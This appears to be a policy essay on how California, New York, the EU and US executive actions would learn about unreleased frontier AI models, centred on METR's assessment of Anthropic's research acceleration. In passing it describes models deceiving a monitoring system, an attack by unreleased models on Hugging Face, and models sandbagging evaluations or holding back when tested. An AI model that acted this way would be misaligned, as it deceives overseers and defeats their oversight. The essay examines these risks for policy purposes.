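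McCandlish did not say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood relative to the policy and new steps on safety and security. Whether that analysis has appeared is unconfirmed. Kaplan's December article gave AECI scores and pretraining losses, but it was about how to choose limits for the whole industry.

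### The August report

On the same day as its assessment, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report, a 186-page document covering February to July. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its rating of the risk at "low", but with noticeably less conviction because its best task-based tests had become too easy for the models.

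METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Because of the redactions, METR could not give its more detailed estimates, so readers don't know how large the understatement was.

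Models 3 and 4 were not finished when the report came out, so hindsight may explain part of the difference between August and November, but not why the public and private versions gave different impressions at the time. METR (2026) had found a different fault in the February risk report, where Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion.

### What readers have to take on trust

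Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks and most of its reasoning about AI's 80 per cent share, including most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also could not publish its detailed description of the data it had received. It did publish a table of important evidence, showing what it could and could not discuss.

Outsiders can partly check these findings by running benchmarks on released Claude models and comparing the results with Epoch AI's index. They can't test Models 2, 3 and 4, so they have to trust Anthropic's scores for the models that show the acceleration most clearly. They also have to trust METR's judgement that AI is the main cause and that no serious bottleneck is close. METR acknowledges that this relies on its judgement more than is ideal for such important questions.

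Zvi thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case. That may be true, but METR says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to combine it. Publishing everything would let other experts try, but they might not agree.

Little suggests that METR adjusted its conclusions to please Anthropic. Two weeks before the company's stock market debut, METR contradicted the impression given by its public report. But the finding wasn't clearly bad for business, since investors may like a company whose product helps it build the next one faster. Neither consideration can replace the missing evidence. A second team with the same access could check whether it reaches the same conclusions from the data.

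## What the law requires companies to report before release

METR learned about Anthropic's unreleased models because Anthropic agreed to share their scores. California, New York and the European Union require companies to report some information about unreleased models, and a US executive order invites them to. The two states' laws are the clearest about internal use, but they require information about the risk of a catastrophe. A company could comply fully without telling anyone how capable its best model is or how much that model speeds up research.

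### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. A model is a "frontier model" under SB 53 if its training took more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. The duties on internal use apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

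Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The duty applies whether or not the developer plans to release the model, so it would cover a model like Anthropic's Model 2 if that model is above the computing threshold.

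The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Faster AI research isn't on the list, so if an unreleased model tripled the pace of a company's research, the company would have to tell California only if its own assessment linked the faster pace to one of those outcomes.

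SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and manages the risk from internal use, and to follow that framework. The law doesn't directly order companies to assess each internal model, or specify what a summary of an assessment must contain. If a developer's framework provides for an assessment only twice a year, the developer may have nothing to summarise in some quarters.

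The public can read the framework, which must also explain how the company protects unreleased weights from theft. The internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the office may show them only to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 lets officials forward incident reports and employees' warnings to lawmakers, the governor or the federal government, but it doesn't list the summaries among the documents they may forward. Companies must publish a report on a particular model, which they can include in the system card, only when they make the model available to outsiders for more than development or testing.

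According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late amendments to the bill removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The maximum applies to each violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company as large as Anthropic, bad publicity is probably a much stronger reason to comply than the fine.

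Companies also have to report critical safety incidents, including those that involve internal use. They have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

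This definition might not cover even the July attack in which unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Without deaths, injuries or a billion dollars in damage, the attack would qualify only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Late amendments removed contractors from this protection. It doesn't cover employees who talk to journalists, as Mills's sources did.

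The computing threshold may be the law's biggest limit. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. If his count includes everything SB 53 counts, those models are not frontier models under the law, however capable they are. Anthropic's unreleased models may be larger. California's Department of Technology has to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions.

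### New York

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and catastrophic risk. The main differences are in how the state receives and uses the information:

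| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the office agrees to |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
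| Sharing summaries with other agencies | Not mentioned | Allowed |
| Registration | None | Required of large developers, with renewal every two years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Through registration, New York learns which companies the law covers and who owns them, but not what models they have. From January 2028 the office must also report every year to the governor and legislative leaders. Besides anonymised information about incidents, the office can include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as long as this doesn't expose trade secrets or endanger security. Officials could therefore tell lawmakers what they learn from the internal-use summaries. California's annual report covers only incidents.

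New York's law is weaker than California's in two ways. It has no whistleblower protections, as Kwon and Casper point out. It also covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. It might not cover a model that ran on computers in Texas and served only staff in California, but it probably would once employees in a New York office started using the model.

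Illinois has taken up the subject in SB 315, but how that measure treats internal use is unconfirmed.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for AI systems, which combine a model with the software that lets people use it. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and are strictest for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risk, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

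A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign it give the Commission's AI Office a general safety framework and a Model Report on each model they place on the market. The public gets at most a summary of these documents.

The Code covers AI research more directly than any of the American rules do. It lists the ability to automate AI research and development as a source of systemic risk. A Model Report must describe how the company has used the model to develop other models, and outline how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. This is some of the information an outsider would need to notice research speeding up. But a company only has to produce a Model Report if it places the model on the market, so a model used only internally is covered only if that use counts as placing it on the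 market.

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) covers the arguments for and against applying the Act to models used only inside the company that developed them. The Act applies to companies that place an AI system on the market or put it into service, but it applies to general-purpose models only once the company has placed them on the market. A developer could argue that the rules don't apply to an internal model because it is in service but not on any market.

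The Act arguably covers models that a company uses only internally. Its definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", which appears to cover a company giving a coding agent to its own staff in Dublin. Under recital 97 (recitals are explanatory passages at the start of an EU law), a company that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market. A model needs tools and permissions to do useful research, so almost any internal model that matters would be part of a system.

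Pistillo also considers a shorter argument, that "placing on the market" already includes supplying a model for use in one's own business. The Commission's guidelines support this reading, since one of their examples is a model used for internal processes. But it would leave little difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service, so he finds the two-step argument more persuasive.

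Developers can point to two exclusions in the Act. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 also exempts a company's own model when it is used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that its research agents qualify for this exemption. The Commission could reply that a model that writes much of the next product's code is essential to that product, and that under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recital 97 is of limited help to either side, because recitals help courts interpret a law's articles but can't override them.

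The Act also has two exemptions for research. The first covers models and systems developed and put into service only for scientific research. Pistillo interprets this by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which separates scientific research from product development partly by scale and purpose. That law limits scientific research to less than a tonne of a substance a year, in controlled conditions. By analogy, a small model trained to deceive people so that researchers can study deception in a laboratory would be exempt, but a model that helps to build commercial models would not. The second exemption covers research, testing and development before a system goes into service, and it arguably ends when staff start using the system for their work.

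Pistillo concludes that the Act could apply to internal deployment, with narrow exceptions, but he still called this an open question in May 2026. His reading fits the text well, but it depends on several interpretations in a row, and a company could challenge any of them in court.

Even on his reading, the Act requires a connection with the EU. If a company let only its American staff use its best model, but they sent the model's research results to European colleagues, the Act might still apply, because it also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU.

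### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to powerful AI models. A developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, but faces no penalty for staying out. The National Security Agency, the Treasury, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and others are to develop classified tests that determine which models are good enough at hacking to be covered. The public doesn't see the results. Early access gives the agencies time to strengthen government networks and critical infrastructure.

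The 30-day period is counted back from a planned release, so it never starts for a model that the company does not plan to release. The order does provide for developers and agencies to jointly determine whether models "under development" are covered. The America First Policy Institute finds it unclear whether this lets the government access or test those models, and at what stage.

### One unreleased model under each regime

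Suppose an American company with well over $500 million in revenue has staff in California, New York and Ireland. On 1 March 2027 it finishes training a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, and staff in all three places start using it for research. The model doubles the pace of their work and is better at hacking than any released model. On 20 April, staff discover that copies of the model have been misleading the company's monitoring system during ordinary work, and conclude that this has materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The company retires the model on 31 May without releasing it. The company sends its quarterly summaries to California and New York on 31 March and 30 June.

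| Authority | What it would learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| California | That an incident occurred during internal use | By 5 May |
| | A summary of any risk assessment | 31 March or 30 June |
| New York | That an incident occurred during internal use | By 23 April |
| | A summary of any risk assessment | 31 March or 30 June |
| EU, if internal use doesn't count | The company's general safety framework, but nothing about this model | Already on file |
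| EU, if internal use counts | That the model exceeds 10^25 operations | Probably during training |
| | A Model Report on its abilities, risks and use in developing other models | About 1 March |
| US federal agencies | Whatever the company volunteers | Whenever it chooses |

If the company assesses the model in April, the two states receive their first summary of the assessment a month after the model is retired. They hear about the incident much sooner. Neither state necessarily learns the model's name or that it doubled the pace of research. Only the EU would be likely to get a description of how the company used the model in its research, and only if the Commission and the courts accept the broad reading of the Act.

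The public could read the company's frameworks, but these don't have to mention the model. The incident might appear, without the company's name, in the annual reports that both states prepare for their lawmakers in January 2028, about eight months after it happened.

If training took 9 × 10^25 operations instead, neither state would be entitled to a summary or an incident report, even if the model had the same abilities and did the same things. The training would still far exceed the EU threshold.

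### Gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, the two state laws and a federal bill in January 2026, before Executive Order 14409. They found that it is often unclear whether the rules cover internal models, that assessments at fixed times can't keep up with systems that change constantly, and that regulators have no independent way to find out what companies are running.

Both state laws require a company's framework to describe how it reviews risks before it decides to use a model "extensively internally". Neither says how much use is extensive, so companies can decide how much internal use to allow before that review. Kwon and Casper consider this a critical ambiguity, but it matters less than they suggest, because the rules on quarterly summaries don't use the word and apply to assessments of any internal use.

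The federal bill has a larger gap. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on the day California's governor signed SB 53. The bill would require developers to give the Department of Energy a model's code, training data and weights on request. But if a company refused, the bill would only bar it from deploying the model, and it defines deployment as letting the model out of the company's custody. That would not affect a company that never planned to release the model.

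Fixed reporting dates are a problem because an internal model can change a great deal between summaries. The EU Code handles this better by requiring new assessments when, for example, a model gets more tools or computing power, though the company still judges whether a change is large enough to matter.

The most serious gap is that regulators lack independent information. When a company releases a model, they can learn about it from users, researchers, journalists and competitors. They have none of these sources for an internal model. A regulator may have the power to demand documents but not know which ones to ask for, or from whom. It may even need to know how much computing power a model took before it can show that the law applies, and only the company has that figure. New York's register partly solves this problem by identifying the developers.

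Neither state receives the test data behind the summaries, so officials have to trust the company's account. When METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, it could tell that the public version understated the acceleration because it also had the private version and other internal data. An official with only a summary could not have made that comparison.

Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power and medicine. The US nuclear regulator has inspectors at the plants who can see monitoring data as it comes in, and drug companies submit their plans before starting a trial. In both cases the government learns about the danger while the company is still working out how serious it is.

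### The undisclosed-models loophole

The America First Policy Institute uses the export controls of June 2026 to show how rules can miss the newest models. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it could no longer provide Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to foreign persons. He had reportedly learned that users could bypass the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Officials also feared that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere would use the models.

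According to a leaked version of the letter, the ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. This made it an unusually direct intervention in internal deployment. The state laws, for example, don't restrict which staff may use a model. On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to provide both models to some trusted partners, including their foreign staff. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later.

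The letter named only those two models, so the same foreign employees could still have used a successor, such as the institute's hypothetical "Mythos 5.5," which is even better at hacking. The letter also did not require Anthropic to tell the government what other models it had.

The institute proposes three ways to close the loophole. The simplest is for the agencies that run the Executive Order 14409 scheme to interpret "under development" broadly. A company in the scheme would then give them access to a model as soon as it matched or beat the company's best other model on the classified tests. This wouldn't require a new order, but the scheme would remain voluntary.

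The second option is for the president to require leading companies to submit such models to the National Security Agency, the Treasury and other agencies. The third is for companies to report regularly, perhaps monthly, on their best undisclosed models. They would report the models' benchmark scores, the computing power used to run them, and any weaknesses in the models or the infrastructure around them. This reporting could be compulsory or voluntary.

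Comparing each model with the company's own best would keep a company from avoiding disclosure by improving a model in many small steps, because any step that set a new internal record would count. The drawback is that a company testing checkpoints throughout training might set a new record every few weeks.

The tests under the order measure only hacking. The institute would add other dangers later, such as biological weapons, but doesn't mention AI research. A model that was much better at research but slightly worse at hacking than its predecessor would not trigger disclosure under either of the first two options. Monthly reports would be much more useful for detecting an acceleration, as long as the benchmarks went beyond hacking. A series of scores would show whether progress was speeding up, and the computing figures would show how heavily the company relied on its unreleased models.

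The institute doesn't specify what legal power the president would use to make any of this compulsory. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to impose a similar requirement in October 2023. His order made companies tell the government when they were training models with more than 10^26 operations and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

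### The White House Accord and official inquiries

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

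An auditor with access to internal systems could examine models that release-based rules don't cover. Whether the government or the public would learn anything depends on whom the auditor reports to and what it may publish. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

Official inquiries may produce more information than the accord, because congressional committees and federal agencies can subpoena documents. In September, Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios. On 30 September, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The New York City Council held a hearing on AI risks on 5 October, with witnesses from the companies and people who had recently left them. Inquiries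 like Hawley's usually begin after a problem has become public, so they are a poor way to learn about a model that has caused no visible trouble.

A national law could replace much of the current system. OpenAI called for mandatory federal rules in September, and the California Legislature wrote SB 53 not to apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress passed a law that overrode state laws and applied only at release, California would stop receiving quarterly summaries and officials would know less about unreleased models.

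## The case against early disclosure, and the replies

Whether lawmakers should require companies to report more about unreleased models depends partly on the drawbacks of reporting. Most objections to early disclosure concern publication, because rivals, spies and investors would see the same figures as voters. Two other objections, that reporting discourages honest testing and wastes effort, also apply to confidential reports to a government.

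### Help for rivals

In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the redactions in METR's November assessment. He said that exactly what was driving the company's speed-up was commercially sensitive, and that revealing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If other developers sped up too, the risks that worried METR would get worse. On this view, the more seriously a company takes the danger of an intelligence explosion, the more reason it has to keep the causes secret. McCandlish called this a tradeoff. He thought Anthropic had made the right call but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

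Rivals can use even a vague hint. When OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning but said that it had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length, so other developers knew what was worth trying. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model with similar scores on reasoning tests. METR's full report would probably have been much more useful to rivals, because it estimated how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from computing power, data and better algorithms. A developer could use that breakdown to decide where to spend its money.

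A growth rate reveals much less, because a competitor who knows that Anthropic's scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before still doesn't know which algorithm to change. When OpenAI published its pretraining losses, Pachocki admitted that they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate quoted by thezvi, concluded that such figures can't be very commercially sensitive. That goes a little too far, since OpenAI said it had accepted some competitive disadvantage. But Anthropic published its own losses twelve days later, so two close competitors have now decided that the disadvantage is acceptable.

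How much disclosure hurts a company also depends on whether its rivals disclose. A company that publishes alone shows its rivals how capable its models are and learns nothing in return. If a rule required every company to disclose, each would give up some secrecy but would also learn something about the others.

McCandlish's argument doesn't explain everything Anthropic withheld. In its public risk report in August, the company put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version. Writing "about two" in the public report would not have shown competitors how to achieve the speed-up.

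The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety commitments depend on how fast the company is progressing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic therefore has a good case for withholding methods and the breakdown of causes, but a weak one for withholding scores, growth rates or the uncertainty around them. Outsiders can't tell whether safety or commercial interest motivated any particular redaction, because both are reasons for secrecy.

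### Races and spies

Disclosure could alarm a company's competitors even if it reveals nothing about the company's methods. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, support disclosure but acknowledge this risk. If a company reports that it has moved much of its computing power from serving customers to internal use, competitors might conclude that using AI to do AI research has become more valuable than sales, and move their own computing power to keep up. Details of how internal models are related to public ones could also reveal a new pretraining run long before the resulting model is released.

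Governments could react in the same way. A government that learns a foreign company is making two years of progress in one might fund a crash programme or try to steal the model. Anthropic takes theft seriously. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company's stock market filing warned of attacks by nation-states and of people who might get a job there under a false identity to reach its secrets.

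But secrecy can also cause a race, because rivals without facts may assume the worst. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but by late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had very few. In early 2026, METR found that none of four leading companies was far ahead of the publicly documented models, and this finding could calm a race in the same way. Disclosure would not be reassuring if a company had a large lead, though, which is when the public has the most reason to want it.

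Companies also already advertise their ambitions, so competitors who would race in response have had the chance to do so. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and reads the company as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. Disclosing a measured lead would still give rivals more reason to race, since they can dismiss a sales pitch more easily than a figure that an outside evaluator has checked.

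Foreign intelligence agencies already know that Anthropic and OpenAI are worth stealing from, so a benchmark score would help them less than details of how a company monitors its AI agents and protects its weights. Charnock and colleagues would send those details only to regulators and trusted evaluators, and publish a general description. This deals with most of the danger from spies but less of the danger of a race, because one line saying that a company is suddenly a year ahead could be enough to start one. When a company has gained that kind of lead, there is a real argument for telling officials before the public.

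### False alarms, false comfort and hype

Early figures are often wrong, or at least hard to interpret. In 2026, someone trying to follow how much faster Anthropic was moving could have found all of these:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | "Well short of" a doubling |
| Anthropic's August report, public version | "Not yet" a doubling |
| Anthropic's August report, private version | Just below 2 |
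| System card for Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5, but below a sustained doubling |
| System card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, November | 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| METR, with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

These estimates don't show that Anthropic sped up over the summer, slowed down in September and then recovered, because they don't all measure the same thing. Some compare Anthropic with a world in which it had no AI to help, and others compare it with its own past. Some are lower bounds. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the source of METR's last figure, also reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it did the analysis. METR had two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth,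 or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

A single early figure could therefore mislead people in either direction. The August report could have reassured readers who would have worried if they had seen the figure of "about two". The twelvefold gain reported in the informal Slack polls could have caused panic. A company about to sell shares also benefits from impressive numbers, so some early disclosures will amount to advertising.

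Even accurate figures can give a false impression of acceleration. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share rose, the total would have grown faster even if neither company had. Industry totals for agent hours or research spending could mislead in the same way.

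Frequent reporting also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose four companies report every quarter, and each report has a 5 per cent chance of showing an acceleration that isn't real. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56 per cent. If officials waited for two alarms in a row from the same company, the chance would fall to about 4 per cent, assuming the errors were independent. But waiting for the second alarm would take three months, and if the pace of progress had doubled, companies would make as much progress in that time as they previously made in six months.

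These problems are a good reason not to impose a slowdown based on one early number, but not a good reason to keep the number secret, because people will form a view anyway. Without measurements, members of Congress had to react to anonymous accounts in the press.

Companies can reduce the danger by explaining what a figure doesn't show. When Anthropic announced in June that its engineers were merging eight times as much code, it added that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Some readers may ignore a caveat like that, but careful readers need the company to include it because they can't supply it themselves.

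### Testing less, or testing for the number

A company that has to publish bad test results may decide not to run the tests. Charnock and colleagues, citing earlier work by METR, accept that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely. California's law already has a version of this problem, because it requires a company to summarise only the assessments it makes. A reader commenting on Transformer's article on transparency asked whether governments can require disclosure "without driving models underground". A company could, for instance, call its best model a research prototype and argue that the rules don't cover it.

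Some of the most useful scrutiny happens because a company invites it. David Rein, who works at METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring and securing agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. If Anthropic had to publish every such finding immediately, it might not invite another outside tester.

Developers have less incentive to skip capability tests than safety tests. They need benchmarks to build better models, so they will keep running them regardless of the law. They can improve models without testing whether an agent would sabotage research, or staging a trial break-in. A rule that requires companies to disclose only test results would therefore discourage safety testing the most. A rule could avoid this by requiring the tests themselves, or at least requiring companies to say which ones they skipped.

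Companies can also adjust their tests to get the score they want, which may be high if they hope to impress investors, or low if scoring above some threshold would require expensive safeguards. A company can get a low score without lying by giving the model a basic harness or a small token budget. AISI's estimate of the best models' time horizons on hacking tasks rose from two hours to 14 when it allowed more tokens, so a company that tested with few tokens could make its model seem much less capable than it is when staff use it.

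Publishing the test conditions would expose the crudest ways of understating a model's capabilities, and letting an outside evaluator rerun the test would expose more. Neither would help much if the company had trained the model to do badly, or if the model could tell it was being tested and held back. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders may be unable to verify a report without access to the internal models, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead because a written record could embarrass them later. That seems too optimistic when reporting a low figure saves money now and the record may never become public.

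Charnock and colleagues also warn that a company could defend its own weak safeguards by pointing to a competitor's disclosure of weaker ones. But publication can also lead companies to improve their safeguards if they compete to look responsible. The audit research that Charnock and colleagues cite suggests that people tend to work better when they expect an audit.

### Share sales and securities law

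Anthropic went public in November, and thezvi suggested that securities law might stop it from matching OpenAI's disclosure. He worried about the company's "quiet period", which ran until 14 December, and about investors suing over anything it published that had been missing from its registration statement, the document that describes a company to buyers of its shares.

Legal guides confirm that the first worry has a basis. Gibson Dunn's *Communications during the IPO Process Best Practices and Pitfalls* (2025) says the quiet period lasts until 25 days after the offering. Counting from 19 November, when trading was due to begin, it would end on 14 December. The rules are meant to stop companies from promoting their shares outside the official documents. Ropes & Gray's *Communications During an IPO* warns that the US Securities and Exchange Commission interprets such promotion broadly, and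 that it can include press releases, presentations and website content.

During a quiet period, however, a company may keep talking about its products and operations as it normally does, according to Securities Lawyer 101 (2026). It gets into trouble when the volume, tone or content of its communications changes. The rules loosen once the registration takes effect, but another guide from Securities Lawyer 101 (2026) still advises companies to avoid inconsistent statements and keep consulting their lawyers.

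Anthropic's own conduct shows how much room this leaves:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic files its registration statement |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment, and McCandlish comments on it |
| 18 November | Anthropic sets the price of its shares |
| 4 December | Kaplan publishes Anthropic's pretraining losses |
| 14 December | The quiet period ends |

METR wasn't selling shares, so its freedom to publish is weak evidence that Anthropic had the same freedom. But McCandlish wrote about the speed of Anthropic's research two weeks before the sale, when the rules were strictest, and Kaplan published a new kind of figure during the quiet period. Anthropic's lawyers may have delayed or softened these statements, but the law evidently did not forbid them.

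Liability for a filing lasts longer than the quiet period. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement was misleading or left out an important fact that it had to include. thezvi worries that once Anthropic publishes a capability figure, a shareholder could ask why the filing didn't contain it and then dispute every choice behind the figure. This gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. For example, in the filing, Anthropic says that Amodei's September call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

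Companies can face the same liability for staying silent. Anthropic warns in its filing that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate them properly, CBS News reports. American courts have let investors sue over warnings that presented a risk as hypothetical when it had already materialised. If a company knows that its models are already developing too quickly to evaluate properly, it may be safer to disclose this than to keep describing it as a possibility.

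When a listed company keeps price-sensitive news internal, staff who know it could trade on it. According to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, most Anthropic employees must eventually schedule their share sales in advance, partly so that executives can discuss sensitive information with them more openly. Publishing more reduces the risk of insider trading because it leaves staff with less information that investors lack.

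Securities law is thus a reason to word disclosures carefully and to avoid publishing a surprising new figure in the weeks around a share sale, but it doesn't justify permanent secrecy. A company that published capability figures on a fixed schedule would have less trouble with the law, since its next report would be routine.

### Effort for an unlikely event

Some people doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen. Naam saw no sign of one in OpenAI's results on real research tasks. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, and limits on computing power could keep them too weak. A sceptic can accept that AI doubled the pace of one company's research and still expect the pace to level off. On this view, a special reporting system would produce years of paperwork about ordinary technical progress.

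The paperwork itself should be affordable for a large company. Charnock and colleagues did not analyse the cost, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and decide who reports on them. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's thorough assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff a little over eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year, plus the time of the Anthropic employees who helped. Anthropic, which Mint valued at around $1.5 trillion, can spare the money more easily than the time of its best-informed researchers. The work would be much more of a burden for a small developer.

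A bad decision based on the reports could do far more harm than the burden of producing them. If officials mistook a temporary spurt in AI progress for an intelligence explosion and forced companies to slow down, the public would get useful products later. The Indian Express reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump both disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown. People who oppose a slowdown don't necessarily oppose disclosure, but they have reason to be wary of figures that others want to use to justify one.

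Reporting could be worthwhile even if an explosion is unlikely, because the harm could be so large. Suppose reporting costs the industry $100 million a year, and the chance of an explosion in any given year is 1 per cent. The reports would be worth their cost if they reduced the expected damage from an explosion by more than $10 billion. They would do so only if someone could act on the warning in time. A sceptic who thinks governments would ignore or misread the figures has a better argument than one who merely thinks an explosion is unlikely.

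Sceptics also stand to gain from the data. If better models add little to research, capability growth should slow again after a spurt, and published scores would show it. That evidence would weaken the case for a slowdown more than argument alone could. The reports would be useful even if progress never sped up again, for example to warn hospitals about a model that is good at hacking. The objection still counts against an elaborate system with dozens of measures, but much less against a handful of figures that companies already collect.

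### Telling a government in confidence

Confidential reporting to a government would meet some of these objections and make other problems worse:

| Objection | Effect of reporting in confidence |
|---|---|
| Rivals learn how to go faster | Mostly met, unless officials leak the details or take them to a new employer |
| News of a lead starts a race or attracts spies | Fewer rivals hear the news, but government files become a target |
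| Early figures mislead people | No public panic or hype, but fewer people who could spot a mistake |
| Companies test less or manipulate results | Companies may be more candid, but still have reason to hide results that could bring penalties |
| Securities law | Mostly met, since the company isn't promoting itself to investors |
| The effort is wasted | Not met, because the report still has to be written |

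Disclosure could increase the danger from spies, because one government office would hold several companies' secrets. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check files on more than 21 million people from its personnel office. An agency that received monthly reports on every company's best models, including their security weaknesses, would be at least as attractive a target. The agency could limit the damage by asking for less information, or by reading the most sensitive records at the company without taking copies.

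Capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, would also be harder to notice. Few people outside the companies can interpret the data. Even METR relied on two Anthropic employees to understand the records, and government officials would probably need similar help. Some officials might also hope to work for the companies later. If the reports were public, academics and competitors could point out when the agency had been too trusting.

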